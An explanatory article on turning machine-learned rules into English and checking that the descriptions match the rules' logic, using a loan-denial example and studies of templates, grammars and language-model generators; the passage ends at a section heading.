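# Turning machine-learning rules into text and checking that the text matches the rule

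## What a rule is and what it means for a description to match it

In machine learning, a rule is a statement that if certain conditions hold, a conclusion follows. The conditions form the body of the rule and the conclusion is its head. Each elementary piece, such as "income is below 30,000", is an atom. Some programs learn rules directly from data, to make predictions or fill gaps in a database. Others extract rules from a trained model that is too complicated to read, to give people a shorter account of its decisions. The output is usually a set of formulas, which are slow to read even for people who know the notation. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, remark that a list of more than about ten rules can be daunting.

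Many systems restate each rule in ordinary language. A generator, which may be a program that fills in sentence patterns or a large language model, writes a description from the rule's formula. A loan officer or database editor then works from the description and may never see the formula, so it matters whether the two have the same content. No current method can check this for free text in general, although several can check parts of it.

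### Where rules come from

A decision tree is the most familiar source. It sorts each case through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, and a path from the root of the tree to one of its leaves is a whole rule, with the tests along the way joined by AND. Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021), in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, used trees to find groups of customers whom a software company's email campaign had missed. To test the method they deleted one such group from the mailed customers themselves, and the tree recovered it. The rule looks roughly like this:

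profile age > 1500 days AND profile age ≤ 1800 days AND days since last email ≤ 50 ⇒ missing from the mailed group

Rules also come from knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object. The triple father(Elvis, Lisa) records that Elvis is Lisa's father. In an atom of a mined rule, a variable may stand in for the subject, the object or both. A Horn rule joins several such atoms by AND in its body and has a single atom as its head. Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues (2013), in *AMIE*, the paper that introduced a widely used mining program of that name, give this example:

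motherOf(m, c) ∧ marriedTo(m, f) ⇒ fatherOf(f, c)

If m is the mother of c and m is married to f, then f is the father of c. Each letter can stand for anyone, but it must stand for the same person throughout the rule. Replacing the letters with actual people gives an instantiation of the rule. If the graph contains every atom of the instantiated body, the instantiated head is a prediction.

Some positions in a rule hold constants, which are fixed entities, instead of variables. *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025), a study of using language models to describe rules, quotes a rule mined from the knowledge graph Freebase: any rocket engine with hydrogen peroxide as its oxidizer is made by NPO Energomash. The engine is a variable, while the oxidizer and the manufacturer are constants. A description that replaced these constants with "a certain oxidizer" and "a certain company" would lose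 the details that make the rule informative.

Variables that occur only in the head cause a less obvious difficulty. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) compares two rules whose formulas differ by one letter. Both apply to citizens of countries with an official language. The first predicts that such a person speaks that language. The second has a variable in the head that doesn't appear in the body, so it predicts only that the person speaks some language.

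Rules can also be extracted from a language model's behaviour. Companies use language models as judges of text, for instance to label a user's request as harmful or harmless, often without any account of the policy behind the label. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents GloVE, a method for writing that policy down. For each request, a language model first proposes concepts for and against the label. A separate technique identifies the words that influenced the judge, and a second prompt discards any concept those words do not support. For example, one judge labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful, and the resulting explanation was "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry". GloVE then merges similar concepts across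 many such explanations and outputs general rules of the form IF u DESPITE v₁, …, vₙ.

Across seven datasets, these rules matched the judge Granite Guardian's label in 71% to 98% of cases and LlamaGuard's in 57% to 97%.

A GloVE rule with DESPITE concepts fires only if u and at least one of those concepts are present, so its body is u AND (v₁ OR … OR vₙ). In ordinary English, "harmful if it asks for a weapon, despite a video-game setting" means that the setting makes no difference, but the GloVE rule would not fire on a request for a weapon with no mitigating context. Copying the keywords into a sentence therefore misdescribes the formula. In a study with 18 participants, people who had read GloVE's rules predicted the judge's label correctly 60% of the time, against 58% for people who had read rules from an older method. With two labels to choose from, neither figure is far above guessing.

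Atoms can mislead as easily as connectives. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from language models fine-tuned to classify text. It translates the classifier's internal states into words from its vocabulary, and the rule depends on which words appear in that readout. An atom named *bad* is true when "bad" appears in the readout, whether or not the word is in the input. On average, only 9.8% of activations coincided with the word appearing in the input. For the input "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the atom *amazing* was also true, triggered by "soooo". NOT *bad* means only that the readout lacked the word, so the text may still be negative. A generator given only the formula lacks this information.

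### A running example, and what counts as a match

One small rule is enough to make most of these differences visible:

Deny the loan if income is below 30,000 AND (there are at least two late payments OR the account is under a year old).

Let I stand for the income condition, L for the late payments and A for the young account. The body is I and (L or A). Three atoms allow eight kinds of applicant, and the rule denies the three kinds that combine a low income with the late payments, the young account or both. A decision tree could represent the same rule as two paths, one for "I and L" and the other for "I and not-L and A". Horn rules have no OR in their bodies, so a Horn-rule miner would need two rules with the same head.

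A description matches a rule if the two have the same truth conditions, meaning that applying either one would result in denial in exactly the same possible cases. The wording and order can differ. For example, "Applicants earning under 30,000 are refused, unless they have fewer than two late payments and have held the account for at least a year" matches the formula, although it looks quite different. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li's raters used a somewhat stricter standard, which required a correct text to include every component of the rule in the rule's exact logical flow. That standard is easier to apply by eye, but a rater who took it literally could mark down the "unless" sentence just for its order.

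Without the brackets, the formula becomes "Deny the loan if income is below 30,000 and there are at least two late payments or the account is under a year old." Some readers will take this as (I and L) or A, which would wrongly deny an applicant who earns 80,000, has never missed a payment and opened the account six months ago. The sentence has two possible sets of truth conditions and only one is right, so it cannot count as a match unless something makes clear which is meant.

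A description matches a rule only if the two agree on every possible case, including cases that aren't in the data. If no one in the lender's files combines a high income with a young account, the two readings agree on every applicant on record. They are still different rules, and they will disagree on the first such applicant. A match is a claim about logic, so a solver can prove it when both the rule and the description are formulas. If the description is in English, a person or program must first translate it into a formula.

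Thresholds need the same care. Wolf and colleagues put their tree's conditions into the pattern "[covariate] is [lesser/greater] than [amount]", although the tree's own comparison is "less than or equal to", so a case exactly on the threshold gets the wrong description. This matters little for most purposes, but more when the quantity is a whole number, such as a count of late payments.

The rule "deny if I and (L or A)" doesn't specify the outcome for applicants who don't meet its condition. Writing "deny only if" adds the claim that there are no other grounds for denial. That claim is correct if the rule is the lender's entire policy and approval is the default, but false if the rule is one of forty.

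### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

Faithfulness here means that a description states the whole content of the rule and nothing else. Fidelity is the agreement between an extracted rule and the model it came from. GloVE's percentages measure fidelity, so they don't show whether an English summary of its rules is any good. Plausibility is how convincing a description sounds. A description can be faithful to a rule that is wrong about the model, and people can find a description convincing even when it is wrong about both the rule and the model.

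Other work uses the term "faithfulness" more loosely. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning process. This is much harder to check than whether a text matches a rule, because the rule is written down, while nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on various proxies for faithfulness, that these proxies can lead to different conclusions, and that validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

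The difference affects two of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations. They argue that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, because people who understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who do not understand it can only report how plausible the explanation seems. This argument is much weaker when the rule is explicit, because a person who can read the formula can compare the text with it. The argument still fully applies to a rater who sees only the text. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than giving a yes or no, since they hold that any explanation of a complex model is an approximation and must lose something. This seems right for the step from model to rule, but the step from rule to text need not lose anything, so a description of I and (L or A) can be fully correct.

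Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate why plausibility should be separated from faithfulness. A judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case. Language models make this case more likely. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) reports that their explanations are more plausible than those from other methods but lack guarantees of faithfulness, and that the same prompt can produce different explanations.

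Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe a case from credit scoring. Their generator worked from a short list of factors with a signed number for each, positive if the factor raised the applicant's estimated risk and negative if it lowered it. The applicant was 34, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The generated text listed the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture plan as raising the risk, but age, income and the venture plan had negative numbers. The text omitted the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. Pratama and Tseng comment that the paragraph would pass casual review. They also note that this single case, from a small model of 2.7 billion parameters, gives no failure rate. The reversal occurred even though the prompt included the correct signs.

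### How errors add up

Readers of a description often care about the model, but the description is of a rule that may not fully match the model. Suppose the loan rule, with approval as the default, agrees with the lender's model on 90% of applicants, and the description agrees with the rule on 95%. In the worst case, the 10% on whom the rule and model differ and the 5% on whom the description and rule differ are different people, so the description agrees with the model on only 85%.

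If the text disagrees with the rule at rate a, and the rule disagrees with the model at rate b, then the text agrees with the model at a rate of at least 1 − (a + b). Agreement may be higher because, with only two possible outcomes, the text and the model match whenever both differ from the rule. In this example, it could reach 95%. The bound requires both rates to come from the same population, so a figure of 90% from real applicants can't be combined in this way with one of 95% from randomly generated test cases.

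Errors partly cancelled in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Their 16-atom rules agreed with the original classifiers on 88.8% of inputs, averaged over six tasks. They then ran the same rules with a small separate model that predicted the truth of each atom from the input text. These runs matched the original rule's decision 88.2% of the time, so the bound guarantees only 77% agreement with the classifiers. The actual agreement was 91.1%, higher than for the original rule, because most of the wrong predictions moved the decision towards the classifier's. A description's errors could cancel in the same way, so readers who followed it might predict the model very well while misunderstanding the rule. High agreement between text and model is therefore weak evidence that the text is faithful to the rule.

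If a rule set reproduces a judge's labels 57% of the time, a flawless description of it will also reproduce them 57% of the time.

### Rules that hold only some of the time

The loan rule, taken as a lender's policy, has no exceptions. Most mined rules have exceptions, so Ławrynowicz and colleagues call them soft rules. For example, people born in a country usually speak its official language, but some grew up elsewhere and may not speak it. A description of a soft rule has to convey how strong the regularity is, which mining programs indicate with numbers attached to each rule.

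Take the rule worksIn(x, y) ⇒ livesIn(x, y), "people live in the city where they work", and an invented graph of seven people:

| Person | Works in | Lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lyon | Lyon |
| Ben | Lyon | Lyon |
| Carla | Turin | Turin |
| Dev | Turin | Milan |
| Eva | Ghent | no record |
| Finn | no record | Ghent |
| Gita | no record | Lyon |

Support is the number of distinct subject–object pairs for which the graph contains both the body and the head. Ana, Ben and Carla qualify, so support is 3. Head coverage divides support by the number of recorded facts with the head's relation. The graph has six facts about where people live, so head coverage is 3/6, or 50%. Standard confidence divides support by the number of pairs that satisfy the body. Five people have a recorded workplace, so confidence is 3/5, or 60%. *Enhancing Embedding Representations of Biomedical Data using Logic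 Knowledge* (2023) describes head coverage as a measure of recall (how much of the relation the rule accounts for) and confidence as a measure of precision (how often the rule's predictions are on record).

Eva may well live in Ghent, but the graph has no entry for her home. Standard confidence still counts her against the rule because it treats whatever is missing from the graph as false. Galárraga and colleagues proposed an alternative that assumes a graph listing one home for a person lists all of them. Dev then remains a counterexample, Eva is no longer counted, and confidence rises to 3/4. The assumption works well for birthplaces but badly for languages. Ławrynowicz and colleagues point out that a graph listing only French for Emmanuel Macron would then count as evidence that he speaks no English.

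So "60% of people live where they work" describes the rule poorly, even though the number is right, because the 60% is the share of recorded workplaces for which the graph also has a matching home.

Leaving the number out is worse. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *AMIE* project page states one rule as people having children in common are "frequently" married. The word "frequently" is part of the rule's content, but it would not suit every rule the program can output. In the short paper that preceded Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li's study, also titled *Rule2Text* (2025), the miner kept any rule with a confidence and a head coverage of at least 0.1. A rule at that threshold has a recorded conclusion in one case out of ten, so a sentence like "if a person works in a city, that person lives there" would grossly overstate it. Tree paths can need a number too. Wolf and colleagues stop splitting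 a branch once more than 90% of its cases belong to the group of interest, and their sentence pattern has no place to mention the cases that don't.

A percentage is not enough when a rule's exceptions have a pattern of their own. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from GPT-2 small, an early language model. In one illustration, a rule makes "English" a more likely next word after a Canadian city followed by "speaks", while another rule suppresses "English" if the city is Montreal. They found such suppressing rules for more than a quarter of the features in the model's first layer. People who describe a feature by reading the texts that activate it tend to miss these rules because the exceptions are not among those texts.

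Finally, a description must state the rule's scope, meaning the cases and circumstances to which it applies. Yuan and colleagues explain that a rule in a rule list is active only when the conditions of all the rules before it have failed. For example, the fifth rule in a list might read "if the account is under a year old, deny". A description that only repeated those words would wrongly include applicants already covered by the first four rules. Scope can also include whose judgement a rule reflects. *Who Sees the Risk* uses GloVE to produce separate policies for different stakeholders in the same AI system, so a description of each policy has to name the stakeholder.

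For the invented graph, a complete description might be: "Of the five people in this graph with a recorded workplace, three have a recorded home in the same city, one has a recorded home in a different city, and one has no recorded home." This is much clumsier than "people live where they work", and a generator told to be brief and natural will tend to produce the shorter sentence.

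## Writing descriptions with templates and grammars

Programs used fixed patterns to turn formulas into English long before language models existed, and many still do. Such a program always produces the same text for the same formula, and a programmer can trace a wrong word to the pattern that produced it. The English is often clumsy. How clumsy it is depends partly on the starting formula, because every rule can be written as many equivalent formulas, and each produces a different sentence.

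### One rule, many formulas

Take the body of the loan rule again, with I for an income below 30,000, L for at least two late payments and A for an account under a year old. All four formulas in this table pick out the same applicants:

| Formula | Read out almost word for word |
|---|---|
| I ∧ (L ∨ A) | income is below 30,000, and there are at least two late payments or the account is under a year old |
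| (I ∧ L) ∨ (I ∧ A) | income is below 30,000 and there are at least two late payments, or income is below 30,000 and the account is under a year old |
| I ∧ ¬(¬L ∧ ¬A) | income is below 30,000, and it is not the case that there are fewer than two late payments and the account is at least a year old |
| ¬(I → (¬L ∧ ¬A)) | it is not the case that if income is below 30,000, then there are fewer than two late payments and the account is at least a year old |

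The list is endless, since anyone can add another pair of negations. One remedy is to choose a standard formula for each meaning and have the text generator accept only that one. Shieber (1993), in *The problem of logical form equivalence*, objected that this only moves the work to the reasoning program that the generator serves, which would then have to find the standard formula for whatever it had to express. A rule miner or tree learner is in this position. Its formulas reflect how it searched the data, and the search does not favour formulas that read well.

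It would help if a generator could always tell whether two formulas are equivalent. In propositional logic, where formulas consist only of atoms joined by AND, OR, NOT and IF, it can do this by checking every combination of true and false atoms, which is eight cases for the loan rule. First-order logic adds variables with "for all" and "there is", and no program can correctly decide whether two formulas are equivalent for every pair of first-order formulas.

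### Cleaning up the formula

A generator can get around this by rewriting the formula only in ways that are known to preserve its meaning. In the simplest case, a tree path tests one quantity several times. Suppose it requires a profile age above 1,200 days, then above 1,500, then at most 2,400, then at most 1,800. Keeping the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit gives "above 1,500 and at most 1,800 days", which is true of exactly the same customers.

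Some merges need information that the formula doesn't contain. *FOLD-R++* (Wang and Gupta, 2021) includes a learned rule that requires an age above 62 and at most 63. If the data give ages in whole years, this means "aged 63", but a program needs to be given that fact about the data before it can merge the two conditions.

Negations are worth removing because people read them badly. Two negations in a row cancel, so ¬¬P becomes P. De Morgan's laws move a negation across a bracket and swap AND with OR:

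¬(P ∨ Q) ⇔ ¬P ∧ ¬Q

¬(P ∧ Q) ⇔ ¬P ∨ ¬Q

The third formula in the table becomes the first in two steps. De Morgan's law turns ¬L ∧ ¬A into ¬(L ∨ A), which gives I ∧ ¬¬(L ∨ A), and the double negation then cancels.

Pruning a decision tree also shortens the text, but it can change which cases the tree picks out. Wolf and colleagues, for example, stop splitting any branch that holds less than 1% of the group they want to explain. A description written after pruning may therefore be accurate for the pruned tree but wrong about the original one.

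### Whether the shortest formula reads best

In *Is Shortest Always Best?*, Calò, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested whether a generator should choose the shortest of several equivalent formulas. Their propositional formulas came from a corpus of students' answers to logic exercises, many of them about cubes, tetrahedra and other shapes. They measured length by counting atoms and connectives, and used a solver to find every equivalent of minimum length. Of 1,092 formulas, 680 had a shorter equivalent, and the average length fell from 7.1 symbols to 5.5.

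A formula can have several shortest equivalents. One ten-symbol formula shrank to seven symbols in several ways. One result amounts to "if a and c are both tetrahedra, then at least one of them is large". Another amounts to "if c is a tetrahedron then c is large, or if a is a tetrahedron then a is large". Both are the same length, but the second takes more thought to understand.

The researchers then fed original and shortened formulas to three related generators: a nearly literal one, a grammar that writes more fluent English, and LoLa, an extension of that grammar that also simplifies formulas. Forty-two people rated the texts from 1 to 7. The fluent grammar's texts from shortened formulas received the highest average ratings, 5.19 for comprehensibility and 4.89 for fluency. LoLa's ratings did not differ significantly from those of any shortened version, even when it started from the original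 formulas. LoLa simplifies with a list of standard laws and is not guaranteed to find the shortest equivalent, so finding the true minimum had no clear benefit. The raters agreed with one another only weakly, so small differences in ratings are weak evidence.

In the cases where shortening helped most, it had mainly removed repetition and double negation. One original formula contained a negated "if" and repeated a fact. The shortened version produced "c is in front of e and in back of a", which scored 2.71 points higher for comprehensibility.

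Raters who found a text hard to understand chose ambiguity as a reason 330 times, complexity 306 times and length only 110 times. Shortening the formulas still reduced ambiguity complaints about the nearly literal generator from 119 to 39. Shorter formulas tend to have fewer connectives, and so fewer ways to group them.

The loan rule is an exception. I ∧ (L ∨ A) has five symbols, and no equivalent formula is shorter, but the seven-symbol (I ∧ L) ∨ (I ∧ A) is harder to misread in English because it repeats the income condition on both sides of the "or". A generator that uses the short version has to show the grouping another way, such as with "and either … or …" or a bulleted list.

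### A template for tree paths

Wolf and colleagues use a simple program to describe a path through a decision tree. The program starts at the root and follows the path to the chosen leaf. At each node, it records the quantity tested, the direction of the comparison and the cutoff as a condition in a list. It then writes each condition in a fixed pattern. For the missing email customers of the previous section, this gives something like "profile age is greater than 1,500, profile age is lesser than 1,800, and days since last email is lesser than 50".

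This is awkward, but the grouping can't be wrong, because AND joins all the conditions on a path and neither brackets nor order would change the meaning. Errors in a template are also systematic. The boundary mistake mentioned earlier, "less than" for "less than or equal to", occurs in every such condition, so changing the pattern to "at most" corrects them all.

Describing the whole tree is harder. Each path to a "deny" leaf is a separate way of being denied, so the template joins the paths with OR, and many of them may share most of their conditions. The template cannot detect when two paths could merge into one shorter rule.

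### Declared readings for rules with exceptions

FOLD is a family of programs that learn rules with exceptions. A FOLD program first looks for conditions that cover the positive examples. If some negative examples still satisfy those conditions, it swaps the two groups and runs again to learn what makes the negatives different. In a standard example, it learns that birds fly and then that penguins are an exception:

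fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X)

ab0(X) :- penguin(X)

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". The program generates the name ab0, short for "abnormal", so the first line means "X flies if X is a bird and exception 0 does not apply".

Wang, Shakerin and Gupta (2021), in *A Clustering and Demotion Based Algorithm for Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, turn such rules into English using phrases that the user writes in advance. Each predicate has a phrase with a place for the variable, and the translator fills in the phrases and joins them. Exceptions have no meaningful names, so they all share one pattern, as in "abnormal condition 1 applies to tumor X".

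Their example comes from data on breast tumours. In the translation, a tumour is malignant if its clump thickness is above 3 and at most 4, "unless abnormal condition 1 applies and abnormal condition 2 applies". Most readers would conclude that both conditions must apply to block the diagnosis. But in the standard form of these rules, the exceptions appear as NOT ab1 AND NOT ab2, so either condition alone blocks it. Because "unless" already contains the negation, the AND should have become OR by De Morgan's law, giving "unless abnormal condition 1 or 2 applies". The text for condition 2 also leaves out the number after "is less than", which readers will notice, though they will probably miss the wrong "and".

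Numbered exceptions become harder to follow when they have exceptions of their own. Wang and Gupta trained a later version on census data and obtained 13 rules for predicting income. The first predicts that people who are not married to a civilian spouse earn at most $50,000, unless exception 4 or 5 applies. Exception 4 covers people with a capital gain above 6,849, unless exception 1, 2 or 3 applies, and exception 1 covers anyone aged 20 or under. So the first rule applies again to an unmarried 19-year-old with a capital gain of 8,000. Translating each line separately keeps the sentences short, but readers must work out for themselves which exceptions cancel others. Putting everything in one sentence nests the "unless" clauses inside each other.

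Their toolset also uses s(CASP), a program that runs the rules and prints a justification for each prediction. Without declared readings, the English is close to code, as in "there is no evidence that 'ab4' holds (for 30)", where 30 is a person's number in the data. The justification then gives this person's capital gain as 0 but omits the limit of 6,849 that makes this relevant. Wang and Gupta consider the result easy to understand, but their experiments measure accuracy and speed, not how well readers understand it.

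The phrase "there is no evidence that" is clumsy but correct. In these programs, "not" means the program failed to prove something. If a person's marital status were missing from the data, the condition "not married" would hold. The translation "the person is not married" would be smoother, but it is a stronger statement than the rule's condition.

### A grammar for whole formulas

Templates with a gap for each variable work well when the logical structure is simple, but nested formulas need a grammar. In *Translating between Language and Logic*, Ranta (2011) wanted to make formal systems such as theorem provers accessible to people who aren't logic experts, and showed that simple but useful interfaces are easy to build.

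The system first parses the formula into a tree, which records how its parts fit together without committing to the wording of any language. A second set of rules then writes the tree out in English or one of five other languages. Between these two stages, the program can change the tree to make the sentence more natural. Calò, van der Werf and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing and Evaluating the Grammatical Framework Approach to Logic-to-Text Generation*, illustrate this with a formula about numbers:

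∀x(Number(x) → (Even(x) ∨ Odd(x)))

A literal version would be "for all x, if x is a number, then x is even or x is odd". The two atoms after the arrow share a subject, so the program can join them into "x is even or odd". Because "is a number" only limits what x can stand for, the program can replace x with "every number". The result is "every number is even or odd".

Some variables are harder to remove. For the mined rule about mothers and husbands, such a system would produce something like "for all m, for all c, for all f, if m is the mother of c and m is married to f, then f is the father of c". The rule involves three people, and the sentence has to distinguish them.

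The system accepts predicates with one or two arguments, which suits knowledge graphs. It has no equals sign, so it can't express "exactly one" or "a different person". It also can't compare numbers directly, so to use the loan rule, someone would have to define a predicate such as LowIncome(x) and give it the English reading "x has an income below 30,000". The threshold would then be part of the dictionary entry, which could easily be left out of date when the rule changes.

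### How faithful the grammar's sentences are

Calò and colleagues asked ten master's students who knew logic to assess Ranta's output. Each student saw 25 formulas with English translations: ten from the exercise corpus, ten generated at random by a program, and five with deliberate mistakes to check that the student could read formulas. The students judged about 91% of Ranta's translations faithful (93% for the corpus and 88% for the random formulas). On scales from 1 to 5, the translations averaged 3.99 for comprehensibility and 3.26 for fluency.

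The researchers think the students rejected the rest because the sentences were ambiguous and the students took them in a sense the formula didn't have. They do not think the system mistranslated the formulas, since its rules are deterministic and follow the structure of the formula. A textbook example of this ambiguity is "Everyone loves someone", which can mean that each person loves somebody or other, or that there is one person whom everybody loves.

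The 2023 brevity study gives an example closer to a rule. For the formula P → (P ∧ ¬Q), a nearly literal generator produced a sentence of the form "if P, then P and it is not the case that Q". The sentence can also mean that P implies P, which is trivial, and that Q is false, which doesn't follow from the formula. LoLa started from a shortened formula and produced a sentence of the form "not P or not Q", which scored 4.43 for comprehensibility, against 2.86 for the literal version.

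The explanation is plausible, but those sentences still aren't faithful, because the students had no way to tell which meaning was intended. Each translation also had only one judge, so some ambiguous sentences may have passed because the judge happened to pick the intended meaning. The share of sentences open to misreading could therefore be higher than 9%. A correct grammar prevents mistranslation, but the sentences it produces can still be ambiguous.

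### LoLa's search for a better sentence

The students also suggested edits to 51% of the translations, and their versions were often shorter. Many of the edits amounted to applying a law of logic, such as De Morgan's, before writing the sentence. Calò and colleagues therefore added a search to Ranta's system and called the result LoLa.

LoLa applies each law that fits the original formula, producing a set of equivalent formulas, then repeats the process on each new formula for up to five steps. Without this limit, many of the searches would never end. LoLa then writes every formula it has found as an English sentence and returns the one with the fewest words. It selects by length because the students tended to rate longer translations lower for both comprehensibility and fluency, although both correlations were weak.

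The search can remove much of a formula. One test formula has the form "(b is a cube or b is not a cube) and c is a cube". The first part is always true, so LoLa drops it and writes "c is a cube". This text has the same truth conditions as the formula, but it would fail the stricter standard of the *Rule2Text* raters, who wanted every component of the rule in the text.

When 21 people ranked sentences for fluency, LoLa came first, Ranta's system second and a nearly literal version last. The researchers also found that all three systems do badly on formulas with eight or more connectives, one "if" nested inside another, a negation inside a negation, or a "for all x" that applies to no x. A generator could check for these features and send such rules to a person.

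Choosing the sentence with the fewest words is risky for rules, however, because one of LoLa's laws replaces "if P then Q" with "not P or Q", which is sometimes shorter. For example, one formula in the study means that any cube with something in front of it is small. LoLa expresses it, in effect, as "for every y and every cube x, y is not in front of x or x is small". For the loan rule, simplified to one condition, the same step would give "the applicant's income is not below 30,000 or the loan is denied". This is logically correct, but a loan officer wants to know what leads to a denial, and the sentence doesn't show which part is the condition and which is the conclusion. A generator for rules could avoid this by applying the laws only to the body and leaving the "if" in place.

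### Controlled languages

Another way to reduce ambiguity is to restrict the English. A controlled natural language permits only sentences that have one meaning under its rules. Attempto Controlled English, a well-known example, has a small set of construction rules that determine what a writer may write, and interpretation rules that settle any remaining ambiguity. A parser translates every permitted sentence into a single formula of first-order logic. If a generator writes only such sentences, a program can parse each one and compare the result with the rule.

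The restriction determines how the parser interprets a sentence, but an untrained reader may interpret it differently. In Attempto, "and" binds more tightly than "or" unless a comma changes the order. Without a comma, "income is below 30,000 and there are at least two late payments or the account is under a year old" can only mean (I ∧ L) ∨ A, which is wrong for the loan rule. A generator that follows the convention will put the comma or the repeated condition in the right place, but a reader who doesn't know the convention may still misread the sentence.

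Attempto's developers say that one or two days are enough to learn the construction and interpretation rules, though real proficiency takes longer. That is reasonable for engineers who maintain a rule base, but not for a customer who has just been refused a loan. Another drawback is that controlled sentences often repeat nouns or keep letters such as X and Y where ordinary English would use "she" or "the other one", because a pronoun might refer to more than one thing and a controlled language can't rely on context to settle which, as ordinary prose does.

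### Writing thousands of templates

The usual objection to all these methods is that someone has to supply a reading for each predicate and a grammar for each language. This is manageable for census data with 15 columns, but large knowledge graphs have thousands of relations. Simonazzi and Dal Palù, in *Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Rule Generation for Explainable Data-to-Text Systems*, call manual rule writing the main obstacle to scaling such systems, since it takes both linguistic skill and knowledge of the subject.

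This objection is much weaker now that language models can write the templates. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024) gave sets of triples from a knowledge graph, each with a reference text, to Llama 3 70B and asked it to write Python code that would produce the text from the triples. The code also had to work for other subjects and objects. Their program ran each piece of code and kept it if it finished in time, raised no error and produced a text within five single-character edits of the reference. Otherwise, the model had two chances to correct the code and then one chance to start again.

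After about seven hours, this produced 3,408 pieces of code, and the researchers generated roughly 110,000 more for combinations of relations that might occur together. The finished system doesn't use a language model. It looks for code that fits the relations in the input, splits the input into smaller groups if it finds none, and as a last resort prints subject, relation and object in a row. It wrote the text for the whole test set in 3 seconds on one ordinary processor, while Llama 3 took 6,360 seconds on a graphics card.

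The test for accepting code could pass a text that had lost its negation, because deleting "not" and the space after it takes four edits. This matters for rules, which often need a "not", more than for the triples in this experiment, which state plain facts and seldom need one.

In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) replaced the small templates with complete programs and used no human-written reference texts. One language-model agent writes at least three tests for each relation. Another designs the program, and a third writes its functions. The program then runs on the tests, and a language model judges whether each output is correct. If tests fail, another agent decides whether to rewrite particular functions or start again with a new design. The resulting programs average 168 lines, and 16 of them cover a dataset that needed over 113,000 templates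 with the earlier method.

In both studies, language-processing experts checked a sample of the texts by hand. The table gives the share of texts with each kind of error:

| Study and sample | Generator | Unsupported facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warczyński and colleagues, 75 inputs | model-written templates | 13% | 8% |
| | Llama 3, prompted directly | 7% | 7% |
| Lango and Dušek, 100 inputs | model-written programs | 0% | 6% |
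| | Llama 3, prompted directly | 5% | 6% |

The templates produced more unsupported facts than the language model that wrote them. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that errors accumulated, because the model had written some of the reference texts and the code may have reproduced mistakes in them. The complete programs did better, with no unsupported facts in 100 texts, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. They left out facts as often as Llama 3 did, and some failed on other datasets because the dates were in a different format.

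These systems are unusually easy to repair. Lango and Dušek asked two software engineers to fix every omission that the experts had found. They succeeded in all cases, almost always within five minutes. Each repair applies to all later texts, whereas a prompted model may make the same mistake again.

In Simonazzi and Dal Palù's system, language models propose wording rules, such as using "for" with a duration and "since" with a starting date. A person can inspect and correct each proposal before it enters a program written in Prolog, a logic programming language. The program then produces the text and records every rule it used. They found the inspection necessary because some proposals were inconsistent or too general.

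All three systems describe data rather than rules. A set of triples has no "if", no OR and no variables, which are the parts that caused trouble in the loan and tumour examples. It would be sensible to have a language model write the phrase for each relation, such as "X is the mother of Y", and a small hand-written grammar supply the "if", the "unless" and the grouping. The grammar would stay the same size however many relations the graph had. Its tests would need to include rules with two exceptions, an OR inside an AND, and a value exactly on a threshold.

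## Writing descriptions with language models

The most direct way to use a language model is to put the formula in a prompt and ask for a sentence. Nobody has to write a phrase for each relation, and the model can attempt to describe relations that no programmer foresaw. But no fixed pattern determines the wording, so the only way to find out how often a model describes rules correctly is to test it on many of them. *Rule2Text* is the main such test for rules mined from knowledge graphs. It covers three experiments on prompting, one on filling in missing information, and the training of a small model that can run on an organisation's own computers.

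### Short rules with awkward names

The researchers mined their rules with AMIE and allowed at most three atoms per rule. Each rule therefore has either one condition or two joined by AND, which is simpler than the loan rule. The names caused much of the difficulty.

The prompting experiments used Freebase, where relation labels have the form /domain/type/label. A reader can more or less guess the meaning of a label such as /american_football/player_rushing_statistics/team. But a triple can link only two things, and a record of passing statistics may involve a team, a player and a game. Freebase therefore creates an extra node for the record, called a mediator, and links each participant to it. A rule mined from such data can contain a variable that stands for one of these records, which is harder to describe because English has no everyday word for it.

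Some versions of Freebase remove the mediators and merge each pair of links into one relation, with the two labels run together. The triple that connects the Dallas Cowboys with Tony Romo has this concatenated relation:

/american_football/game_passing_statistics/team-/american_football/game_passing_statistics/player

One concatenated label, for example, means that a team and a player appear in the same record of passing statistics. The researchers explained the label format in every prompt, but concatenated labels still caused problems. When a model added something that wasn't in the rule, the addition was often an attempt to interpret one of these labels.

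AMIE found 6,320 rules in a small version of Freebase, 14,355 in a large version without mediators and 2,965 in a large version with them. People can't check that many descriptions, so each experiment used the 100 rules with the highest head coverage, which is the share of a relation's known facts that a rule predicts. Results for these rules may not hold for the rest.

### Prompts with and without examples

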